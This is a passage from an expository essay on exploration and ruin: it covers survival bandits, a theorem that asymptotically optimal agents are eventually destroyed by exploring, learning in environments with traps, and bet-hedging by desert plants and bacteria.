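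An agent that never tries action 1 therefore gets 0.5. An agent that tries action 1 at step 0 has a one in four chance of finding a permanent reward of 1, which has a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step's reward, goes back to action 0 and gets 0.45. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so trying action 1 at step 0 is better than never trying it.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the improvement had arrived by then, and the chance that it will ever arrive falls to 1/103. Even if the agent would get the full value of 1 in any world where the improvement arrives, another trial would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, while staying with action 0 is worth 0.5. By the same calculation, no further trial is worthwhile after a failure at step 9 or later.

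The agent stops because, under its prior, an improvement becomes less likely the longer it fails to come. If the chance of improvement were instead a constant 1% per step, there would be a 9.6% chance that action 1 had improved ten steps after a failed trial. A new trial would then be worth about 0.503, slightly more than never trying again, so the agent would keep returning to action 1 until a trial succeeded. Whether a rational agent stops exploring therefore depends on whether it expects changes to become rarer. Cohen and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable when trials are risky, given their theorem that agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment end up destroyed or incapacitated.

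An agent can stop exploring rationally and still settle on the worse option. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop choosing Bayes-optimally between two prices has a positive chance of settling permanently on the less profitable one, which economists call incomplete learning. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while a new arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers these equally likely. If each reward again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the Bayes-optimal agent abandons the new arm once its failures outnumber its successes by two. If the new arm is really the good one, this happens with probability 1/16, or about 6%. The agent then earns 0.5 a round instead of 0.8 on average, and never gets evidence of its mistake.

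Greedy agents make this mistake more often. In the same example, a greedy agent that favoured the new arm in ties would give up on it as soon as failures outnumbered successes, and would lose the good arm a quarter of the time. Raghavan and colleagues note that, for any prior over two-armed bandits, a greedy agent has a positive chance of never exploring the better arm. Bastani and colleagues report similarly that sellers who set prices greedily can get stuck at an "uninformative price", where sales match what a mistaken estimate of demand predicts.

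The mistake matters more if the safe arm later fails, because the agent has wrongly judged a good replacement to be bad. In the example, the agent would estimate only a 1 in 17 chance that the new arm is good, and might search elsewhere first.

### Exploration without a bonus

Designers of learning systems often add an explicit incentive to explore, such as a bonus for uncertainty, or make the system sometimes act at random. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested whether a system would explore without either. The study used meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one using the experience in its memory. Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The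 agent then chose actions only by their predicted value.

One test was a bandit with three arms. After each episode there was a 1 in *n* chance that the arms' payoffs changed, so a set of payoffs lasted *n* episodes on average. Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a player who knows the payoffs gets 1. With *n* at 30, the agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling scored 0.61, and ε-greedy, which picks a random arm with a small probability, scored 0.50. The other test was a grid on which the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, with more reward for arriving sooner. Rentschler and Roberts then took away one condition at a time:

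| Set-up | Three-armed bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full (*n* = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens, later episodes count) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task after every episode (*n* = 1) | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not tested |
| Later episodes count for nothing in training | no clear drop | 0.41 |

The agent needs tasks that recur and enough memory to link one episode to the next. The result in the last row surprised Rentschler and Roberts, who had expected exploration to disappear once training stopped rewarding it for later benefits. They conjecture, without a theoretical proof, that the model's predictions vary with the details of its recent record in a seemingly random way, so that choosing the action with the highest prediction resembles Thompson sampling.

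The experiment shows that an agent can explore without a separate mechanism for exploration, so it is not evidence that exploration is unnecessary. On the grid, the agent visited a wide range of squares in early episodes and later kept to routes that led to the goal. Training for reward over many episodes can produce this behaviour because information raises later reward, which is also why the Bayes-optimal agent tries action 1 at step 0. When the task changes after every episode, what the agent learned is out of date before it can use it, and it no longer does better than random play, as the coin game would suggest. The agent also explored imperfectly. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found a goal early by chance and stopped looking.

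Much of the early exploration also came from random play. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on data from uniformly random actions and filled its memory with random play before each test. If some actions were fatal, an agent would have to survive taking random actions to collect such data.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, get varied behaviour by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that the second arm is the rewarding one. With one try, it should always pick the second arm, for an average reward of 0.75. When the better of two tries counts, it should pick the second arm with probability 0.75 on each try, for an average of about 0.81. On MinAtar, a set of simplified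 Atari games, an agent trained this way did better than a standard one with a bonus for random behaviour.

In the two-arm example, the agent learns nothing between its two tries. Trying different arms helps because one success is enough, so it works more like hedging than exploration. The score also ignores how badly the other tries went. Nishimori and colleagues observe that a greedy policy is optimal when the agent has no chance to retry. An agent that dies on its first try doesn't get a second.

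## When does exploring destroy the agent?

Exploring destroys an agent when a trial uses up more resources than the agent has left, or leads to a state it cannot leave. Over a long life, the danger depends on whether later trials are safer than earlier ones. For example, a gambler who has won a lot can survive a bad bet, but an unknown mushroom is just as likely to be poisonous however many meals someone has already eaten.

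### The lasting cost of one pull

In the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues, play ends for good when the agent's budget reaches zero. They focus on arms that pay +1, 0 or −1. If an arm pays +1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability *q*, an agent that starts with *B* units and plays only that arm eventually goes broke with probability (*q*/*p*)^*B*, or with certainty if *q* is at least as large as *p*. For an arm that wins 60% of rounds and loses the rest, the probability of going broke is 30% with a budget of 3 and about five in a million with a budget of 30.

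In an ordinary bandit, a good policy's regret grows so slowly that it becomes a negligible share of the total reward. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve this when the agent has a budget to lose, and their proof relies only on the first pull. Suppose one arm wins 60% of rounds and another 40%, and an agent with a budget of 3 starts with the worse one. Even if it pulls the better arm from then on, its chance of survival drops from 70.4% to 65.4%. The better arm earns 0.2 points a round on average, so this first pull lowers the agent's expected reward by about 9,900 points over a million rounds, and by twice as much over two million. No policy can rule out such a loss, because any arm it favours at the start may be the worse one.

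Every policy does badly with some sets of arms, so Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal. If another policy beats a Pareto-optimal policy with one set of arms by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, it must lose with another set by an amount that is also proportional to the number of rounds.

They also prove a lower bound of this kind on the probability of ruin. The budget is divided into one share per arm, in any proportions. Each arm has a probability that an agent playing only that arm would lose its share, and the bound uses the product of these probabilities. A policy with a lower probability of ruin than this product for some sets of arms must have a higher one for others.

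If a budget of 6 is split equally between the same two arms, the worse arm is sure to lose its 3 units and the better one loses its 3 with probability 30%, so the bound is 30%. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would go broke only 9% of the time. Not knowing which arm is better makes the agent in effect lose the use of half its budget, or nine-tenths if only one arm in ten is good.

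An agent can achieve the bound by permanently dropping each arm once that arm has lost its share. All policies that follow this rule with the same shares have the same probability of ruin, however they choose among the remaining arms. But a surviving agent may have dropped its best arm after early bad luck, and then it earns less than it could for the rest of its life.

Riou and colleagues therefore start with the rule above but bring all the arms back, with larger shares, whenever the budget passes certain thresholds. With three arms, a starting budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds, the first threshold is 810 units, and each arm then gets a share of 270. This policy is Pareto-optimal for reward, and the later exploration adds almost nothing to the risk of ruin because the budget is by then large enough to cover the losses.

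An agent can sometimes explore with no risk of going broke. This is true once its budget exceeds the number of rounds left, because it loses at most one unit a round. It is also true if one arm never loses and the budget is at least the number of arms, because the agent can drop each arm at its first loss and still have at least one unit left.

### Exploit, explore, exploit

Over a long game, a sensible policy's expected reward is roughly its probability of survival multiplied by what it would earn if it could not go broke. The arm that gives the best chance of survival may not be the one that earns the most. Suppose arm X yields +1 with probability 0.10 and −1 with probability 0.01, while arm Y yields +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.3. Y earns more on average, 0.30 a round compared with 0.09 for X, but an agent with a budget of 3 goes broke with probability 0.125 if it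 always plays Y and 0.001 if it always plays X.

An agent that knew both arms would play X first and then Y. If it switched when its budget reached 10, which would take about 78 rounds on average, its total risk of ruin would be about 0.2%, and it would lose about 16 points because of the delay.

An agent that doesn't know what the arms pay must also find the safe one. Riou and colleagues conclude that it should first exploit whatever seems good so far to build up its budget, then explore cautiously for the best-paying arm and exploit that. An agent in an ordinary bandit does most of its exploring at the start, when the information will be useful for longest, but in the survival bandit that is also when a loss is most dangerous.

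If every arm gives a reward of either +1 or −1, the safest arm also has the highest expected reward, so the agent doesn't have to choose between safety and reward. When the safest and most rewarding arms differ, the right time to switch between them depends on how many rounds remain. Riou and colleagues therefore conjecture that no policy that ignores the length of the game can be Pareto-optimal for all arms.

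### Small and large budgets

Riou and colleagues simulated games of 20,000 rounds with three arms. The table shows the share of runs that ended in ruin under UCB, Thompson sampling, UCB with fixed budget shares, and their policy with growing shares. The last column, calculated from the formula above, shows the risk of ruin from playing only the safest arm forever.

| Average payoffs of the arms | Budget | UCB | Thompson sampling | Fixed shares | Growing shares | Safest arm only |
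|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 9 | 9% | 18% | 7% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 9 | 15% | 31% | 9% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.04, 0.01, −0.10 | 9 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 30 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01, 0.002, −0.10 | 30 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% | 30% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs, or 500 in the last row, so a gap of one or two percentage points could be chance. Thompson sampling went broke most often in every row, which Riou and colleagues attribute to its random choices. The last column shows how much of the risk of going broke comes from not knowing the arms. In the second row, for example, an agent that knew the safest arm would almost never go broke.

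A budget of 30 nearly removed the danger with the second row's arms, and Thompson sampling earned the most of any policy there. The same budget was far too small in the last row, where even the best arm gains only one unit per hundred rounds. Whether an agent can explore safely therefore depends on its reserves relative to what its options earn.

Thompson sampling also did better than fixed shares on the reward measure in the first row, although it went broke more than twice as often. The runs that survived earned enough to make up for those that went broke. A designer who compares average rewards could therefore choose the more dangerous policy.

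In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) add a penalty for ruin. Before each choice, their agent simulates 100 possible futures for every arm by redrawing that arm's past payoffs at random. It counts a future that ends in ruin as a loss of the whole budget plus the penalty, and adds a UCB bonus for uncertainty. They tested the agent on eight arms with average payoffs between −0.01 and 0.01, starting from a budget of 0.5. After 500 rounds, ordinary UCB had survived in 19.5% of runs, with an average budget of 0.81. A penalty of 100 raised survival to 73.6% and the average budget to 1.84. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increased survival only to 74.6% and lowered the average budget to 1.74.

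The comparison with UCB makes the new agent look better than it should. By round 500, UCB's exploration bonus is about 1.0 for an arm with an equal share of the plays, while the arms' average payoffs differ by at most 0.02, so UCB does little more than play the arms in rotation. The new agent scores each arm by its total payoff over all the remaining rounds, which makes the bonus less important, so part of its gain may come from exploring less. But an agent can also explore too little. Veroutis and Godin tried versions that explored by occasional random choices, and dropped them because they learned too little in the early rounds, when choices matter most for survival.

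An agent that hasn't found a good option has to explore to survive. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (Manome, Shinohara and Chung, 2023) simulates games in which one arm wins 55% of the time and all the others 45%. An agent that settles on a poor arm is sure to go broke. The games had 8, 32 and 128 arms, with budgets of 80, 320 and 1,280, so the agent could play each arm about 100 times before its money ran out. With 128 arms, Thompson sampling had a low survival rate, while a version of UCB tuned to explore less than the standard one did best. By the formula above, an agent that split its budget equally among the arms would go broke about 13% of the time, whatever the number of arms.

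Payoffs never change in any of these models, so the agent gains nothing by checking old options again. The models therefore measure the danger of exploring but not the benefit of noticing a change.

### Risks that do not shrink

A growing budget can make each new trial safer, but many dangers do not depend on the budget. An untested drug that kills 1% of those who take it is as dangerous for a rich person as for a poor one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a study of robots and other agents that nobody resets after a failure, describes the general case. If the risk of entering an irreversible state is ε₁ in the first step, ε₂ in the second and so on, the probability of surviving every step is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)…. This probability shrinks to zero if the risks stay above some fixed positive level. An agent that someone resets every *T* steps faces the risk for only *T* steps at a time.

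The study concludes that agents without resets will inevitably be trapped unless they can avoid irreversible dangers completely. This is too strong, because an agent may survive forever if the risks shrink fast enough. For example, if successive risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving forever.

But if each trial carries the same risk, however small, the agent has a chance of surviving forever only if it eventually stops making trials. Making them less and less often is not enough. In an earlier example, UCB tested a poor arm about 86 times in 1,000 rounds and only 173 times in a million. If each test had a 1% chance of killing the agent, the agent would have a 42% chance of surviving the first 1,000 rounds and an 18% chance of surviving all million.

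### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can never stop making trials if it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches, over time, the highest possible from its current position. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Such environments may change over time or contain traps. One of them rewards the agent only for correctly saying whether the number of the current step is prime.

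Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than low regret, which requires an agent to do almost as well as was possible from the beginning. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as is possible from where it is now, so even an agent in a trap can qualify, because no other policy would do better there.

The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that the agent's prospects in the true environment never approach a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. Without this assumption, an agent could be in a world that was already as good as possible and have no reason to try anything else.

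The main step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". It shows that in any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise, the agent carries out every plan that a program could, each one infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the plan is to press a red button, and the agent presses it seven times and then never again, although the button remains within reach. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the eighth press, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. This world is also computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it. Since the agent never presses the button an eighth time, it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, it is always one press away from getting the maximum reward forever, but by the No Heaven Assumption, the reward it can expect from its own behavior stays clearly lower. It therefore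 never becomes optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out every other finite number of presses, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans one step at a time.

To prove the theorem, suppose the agent keeps encountering situations in which some plan of fixed length would have at least a 1% chance of destroying it. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or such situations stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

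A version of the theorem also holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which have to approach the best possible value only on average over time. Such an agent must carry out every plan infinitely often from situations that make up a lasting share of its life. Eventually, either it is destroyed or the situations in which it could be destroyed no longer make up a lasting share of its life.

Cohen and colleagues name three existing agents that have one of these guarantees. Their results apply to all three, even without the No Heaven Assumption. One is a form of Thompson sampling that acts as if one possible world were the real one, then switches to another, for longer and longer periods. The others, BayesExp and Inq, explore more when they expect to learn more from it. All three explore less and less often but never stop.

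### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and the agent makes its trials at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent has about a 50% chance of being destroyed within 69 trials, but the 69th trial comes after about 6 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take about 19 trillion years at one step per second.

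Agents that do not explore may also be sure to die eventually. In the example of the hidden change that kills after ten periods, the chance of survival for an agent that never tests halves about every 69 periods. For an agent that tests every ten periods, with a 1% risk per test, it halves only about every 690. Over infinite time both die with probability 1, although the agent that explores typically lives ten times as long. The destruction theorem is therefore not enough to determine whether exploring prolongs life, which requires comparing the rates at which the two dangers kill.

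"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction, as mental hospitals know, so an advanced agent without that capacity must have lost a great deal. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. An agent that found a permanent cure for every danger it faced would also count as incapacitated. The cure would have to be permanent because an agent that could undo it would eventually try to.

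The proof applies to every event that the agent could keep trying to bring about, including welcome ones such as discovering a new medicine, because it uses nothing specific to destruction. Each such event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Most importantly, the theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world. An agent can consider all of these worlds possible without meeting that guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent, for example, may judge a perfect future after the eighth press too unlikely to justify the risk. A designer can also guarantee good performance only in a narrower class of environments, excluding worlds in which an arbitrary action suddenly brings endless reward. The lemma then no longer implies that the agent must try everything. The agent may still destroy itself by exploring, but the theorem does not show that it will.

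In a forum post about the result, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen draws a stronger conclusion: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted entity explore instead. The theorem supports this advice if the agent's only alternative is to try everything forever. It does not show that a limited number of trials is a bad choice, especially if the usual action is also dangerous.

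*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents on a two-armed bandit that may contain a trap. The ordinary Bayesian agents assign a single probability to the world being risky, which may be wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent treats this risk as Knightian uncertainty and chooses the arm with the best worst case. It doesn't need a correct estimate of the danger, but an agent that reasons this way may refuse a harmless option because it cannot rule out a disaster.

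### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent may be trapped in Hell if it tries an action, or miss Heaven if it avoids it. No policy can guarantee a good result, even with more computing power or a longer life.

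Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming, openly or not, that agents can recover from any error. Some theories return the agent to the start at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to judge the agent only against what it could still achieve after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its actions are equally bad. Asymptotic optimality has the same flaw, so the agents in the destruction theorem could meet their guarantee and still be destroyed.

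The assumption also has stronger and weaker versions. Under the standard definition that Baumann and colleagues give, an environment is ergodic if an agent following any fixed rule ends up moving within the same group of states wherever it starts. They call this quite restrictive and show that a weaker condition can be enough, in which the agent can leave every bad state and reach the states where the best policy would keep it. An agent could then recover from serious mistakes, but death and an exhausted budget violate the weaker condition too.

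Some results hold without any such assumption, but they are weaker. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study Thompson sampling in a broad class of environments, including ones with traps, and show that its expected value approaches the best achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. To show that its regret grows more slowly than time, they have to assume that the agent can recover from mistakes.

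The harm from assuming a world without traps depends on where people apply the theory. A news website that shows a dull headline loses a click and can show a better one to the next visitor. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Cohen and colleagues compare assuming there are no traps with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse when real noise has a different shape. But an algorithm built for a world without traps isn't designed to avoid them, so a single trap can end its run.

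## How do plants and bacteria survive by spreading their bets?

A single trap can end an agent's run, but a lineage of plants or bacteria that hedges can survive losing most of its members.

### Seeds that wait

Desert annuals live for one season. A seed that sprouts in a wet year can leave many new seeds, while one that sprouts in a drought may leave none. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, the biologist Dan Cohen (1966) worked out what fraction of such a plant's seeds should germinate each year for its line to grow fastest in the long run. The rest stay in the soil, where most survive but produce no new seeds.

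Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and no cue predicts which is coming. A germinating seed yields four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. If a fraction *q* of the seeds germinates every year, the number of seeds changes by a factor of 4*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) in a good year and 0.9(1 − *q*) in a bad one.

| Fraction germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Average growth | Geometric mean growth |
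|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.046 |
| 0.355 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.078 |
| 0.50 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.050 |
| 0.75 | 3.23 | 0.23 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Full germination has the highest average, 2.0, but the first bad year ends the lineage, so the chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. The average stays high only because a lineage that gets ten good years in a row ends up with about a million seeds for each one it started with.

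If half the seeds germinate, a good year and a bad year together multiply their number by 2.45 × 0.45 = 1.10, an average factor of 1.05 a year. The lineage grows fastest when about 35.5% of the seeds germinate, by a factor of 1.078 a year. Over a century with equal numbers of good and bad years, it then grows about 1,800-fold, compared with 130-fold when half germinate. If fewer than 11% or more than 60% of the seeds germinate, the lineage shrinks.

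Law and Xue (2023) use the same yield and survival rate in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, and give a general formula for the best fraction of seeds to germinate. The fraction is (*pY* − *V*)/(*Y* − *V*), where *p* is the frequency of good years, *Y* is the number of seeds a germinating seed yields in a good year, and *V* is the probability that a dormant seed survives. If *pY* is less than *V*, the best fraction is zero. When *Y* is very large, the best fraction is close to *p*, so a plant with good years 70% of the time should let about 70% of its seeds germinate.

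In 1969, Lewontin and Dan Cohen gave an argument for using the geometric mean to measure growth. Over a long time, nearly every lineage gets close to the expected mix of good and bad years, so a population whose geometric mean growth is below 1 will almost certainly die out, however high its average growth. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, prefer this argument to the one biologists often give, that reproduction is multiplicative, because the expected size of a population is also a product, of ordinary averages. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, complain that some philosophers have uncritically adopted the geometric mean as a definition of fitness.

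### Evidence from the desert

Dormant seeds alone don't show that a plant is hedging its bets. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, give the usual definition, under which a strategy is bet-hedging only if it raises geometric mean growth while lowering average growth. To check both, researchers have to follow a population long enough to see the rare bad years. In 2011, the biologist Andrew Simons reviewed more than 100 studies and found that most offered only the weaker kinds of evidence. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, agreed that firm experimental evidence was "remarkably scant". They also pointed out that noisy chemistry makes cells vary by chance, so the variation doesn't need an evolutionary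 explanation.

The best field evidence comes from annual plants of the Sonoran Desert, which researchers have counted for decades at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. If these plants are hedging, species whose success varies more should leave more of their seeds dormant. *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (Venable, 2007) tested this prediction with long-term records of ten species. The Desert Laboratory, the field station on the hill, reports that 21 years of data support it. Success varies mainly because of rainfall in the growing season, and the species most sensitive to rainfall germinate the smallest fraction of their seeds.

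Researchers later tested whether theory could predict the fraction of seeds that germinate. In 2014, Gremer and Venable used 30 years of data to build a model that included crowding, which Dan Cohen's model leaves out. Seedlings compete, so the best fraction for one plant depends on how many of its neighbours' seeds germinate. They therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable fraction, meaning that if the whole population uses it, no mutant with a different fraction can spread.

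Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, added rainfall to this model. For each of ten species, they estimated how the chance of producing any seed depends on rain, and how many seeds a successful plant produces. The predicted germination fractions explained 69% of the variance in the observed ones. The survival of dormant seeds, which ranged from 27% a year in one species to 83% in another, mattered most. A smaller fraction of seeds germinated in species whose dormant seeds survived better. The fraction was also smaller in species that fail more often in dry years and in those that gain most from wet ones.

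This is much stronger evidence than showing that some seeds wait, because a model built on survival and yield predicts which species wait more. But the comparison covers only ten species, and the model usually predicted that a larger fraction of seeds would germinate than actually did. It may be missing some danger of germinating or some benefit of waiting.

### Bacteria that switch at random

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch hedging evolve. Rainey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Beaumont and others started twelve lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a strain that forms smooth colonies and does not visibly switch between forms. Each line grew for three days in an unshaken tube. The researchers then spread its cells on a plate, rejected every colony that looked like the original strain, and used one colony of the most common new type to start the next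 round in a shaken tube. They kept alternating between the two conditions, and a line could continue only if each round produced colonies that looked different from the type that started it.

In two of the twelve lines, bacteria that switched at random appeared in the ninth round. They formed opaque and translucent colonies, and cells from either kind gave rise to both. *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution* (Gallie, Libby and colleagues, 2015) explains how this happened in one of the lines. Eight earlier mutations had each helped that line through one round. The ninth changed a single letter of DNA in a gene involved in making pyrimidines, which are building blocks of DNA. Pyrimidines became scarcer, and cells with relatively low levels of them now grow a capsule while the others do not. Small chance differences in pyrimidine levels therefore produce two visibly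 different types of cell. The same mutation also caused switching when researchers put it into the original strain.

The experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly in lines that started without it, although in ten of the twelve lines it did not. It is less clear which natural conditions would favour switching. Beaumont and his co-workers thought it evolved because rejecting the founder's type favoured new types, and because starting each round from a single colony removed the usual disadvantage of producing misfits. Rainey and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation suggestive but not conclusive, although later simulations in which switchers displaced non-switchers support it. The set-up is more like an immune system that attacks whichever type has become common than like weather.

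Persisters, bacterial cells that have stopped growing, are a natural example of spreading bets. Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, report that about one cell in a million is a persister in a fast-growing population of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Antibiotics that kill the growing cells may leave the persister alive, and it can found a new population once the drug has gone. Persisters are so rare that they barely slow the population's growth. At this rate, a population of a billion cells would contain about a thousand persisters, while a population of a thousand would usually have none.

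Persisters do not pass their state on. A population regrown from a single persister contains the same small share of persisters as before, even after an antibiotic has killed nearly all the persister's relatives. The share can still change over many generations, because mutants that produce more persisters do better where antibiotics are common. Nguyen and colleagues cite predictions that frequent exposure would favour mutants that produce a thousand times as many.

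In a more direct test, Acar, Mettetal and van Oudenaarden engineered two strains of yeast to switch at random between two types, one strain faster than the other. Each type grew better on a different one of two nutrient supplies. Nguyen and colleagues report that the fast switchers outgrew the slow ones when the supply alternated quickly, and the slow switchers outgrew the fast ones when it alternated slowly. The best amount of hedging therefore depends on how often the environment changes, as does the best amount of exploration in a bandit problem. Because the researchers built both strains, the test shows that matching the switching rate to the environment would help yeast grow, but not that wild yeast do this.

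### Sensing instead of guessing

An organism that could foresee each year would not need to hedge. With perfect forecasts, every seed in the example would germinate before a good year and none before a bad one, and the lineage would grow by a factor of √(4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.90 a year instead of 1.078. Real cues are less reliable. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Dan Cohen extended his model to organisms that receive some information about their environment.

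Suppose a cue, such as early rain, correctly indicates the kind of year 80% of the time. By the formula above, 74% of the seeds should germinate after a good sign and none after a bad one, which raises yearly growth to 1.31. If every seed germinated after a good sign, the lineage would end the first time that sign was wrong, which happens in one year out of ten. A cue that is right 60% of the time raises growth only to 1.10. Building and running a sensor also uses resources, which slows growth. In this example, the sensor is worth having if it reduces yearly growth by less than about 17% with the better cue, or 2% with the worse one.

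In 2005, Kussell and Leibler showed that random switching can beat sensing when the environment changes infrequently. Suppose the environment flips between two states every *T* generations, and only the matching type survives in each. In a lineage that switches at random, a fraction *s* of the members become the wrong type in each generation and die. When the environment flips, only the fraction *s* that switched survives. Growth is highest when *s* is about 1/*T*. Compared with a lineage that always matches its environment, growth per generation is then nearly 30% lower if *T* is 10, but only 0.8% lower if *T* is 1,000. A sensor reduces growth in every generation, whether or not the environment changes. If it reduces growth by 2%, sensing is better when *T* is 10 and random switching is better when *T* is 1,000, provided the lineage is large enough to survive losing 999 of every 1,000 members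 at each flip.

Sensing also fails when the environment changes very quickly because, as Law and Xue note, conditions may have changed again by the time an organism has developed the right trait. In simulations from *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025), a population in a fast-changing environment never has time to adjust, so its mix of types carries little information about current conditions, and that information adds little to its growth. Sensing is therefore most useful at intermediate rates of change, when conditions last long enough for a response but not so long that the sensor is rarely needed. The coin game showed a similar limit on exploration.

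Organisms can also combine hedging with responses to warning signs. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models organisms that can enter a protected state, which has drawbacks, either at random or in response to a warning. If a warning precedes every dangerous period but many warnings are false, the organisms evolve to stop protecting themselves without a warning, and they respond to each warning only with some probability. If danger sometimes comes without warning, it is advantageous for some organisms to protect themselves at random as well. When warnings fail in both ways, the organisms can evolve both behaviors. Desert annuals may also combine hedging with responses to their environment. *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) studies hedging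 together with predictive germination, in which seeds time their emergence to suit the conditions.

A lineage can obtain passive information without any sensor, because selection removes the seeds that sprout at the wrong time. In another part of their study, Law and Xue modeled good years that come in runs averaging five and bad spells that last about five years, give or take two. A seed's age then helps predict the weather, because a seed that has lain in the soil for several years has probably waited out most of a bad spell. If the chance of germinating depends on age, the lineage grows faster than with any constant fraction. The benefit levels off once seeds can distinguish ages beyond the usual length of a bad spell. If each year is independent of the last, age carries no information and a constant fraction is best.

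### Fast growth and long survival

The fraction of seeds that gives the fastest growth is not the safest. Okabe and Yoshimura track the logarithm of population size, which changes each year by the logarithm of that year's growth factor, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After *t* years the total change is roughly normally distributed, with mean μ*t* and standard deviation σ√*t*. The chance that the population has fallen below some small size after a long time therefore depends on the ratio μ/σ, and is lower when the ratio is higher. Maximising the geometric mean growth factor maximises μ but doesn't take σ into account.

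In the seed example, the ratio is highest when about 27% of the seeds germinate, while growth is fastest at 35.5%. The lower germination rate reduces growth only from 1.078 to 1.068 a year, but it cuts the chance that a lineage starting with 1,000 seeds ever shrinks to a single seed from about 6% to about 2%.

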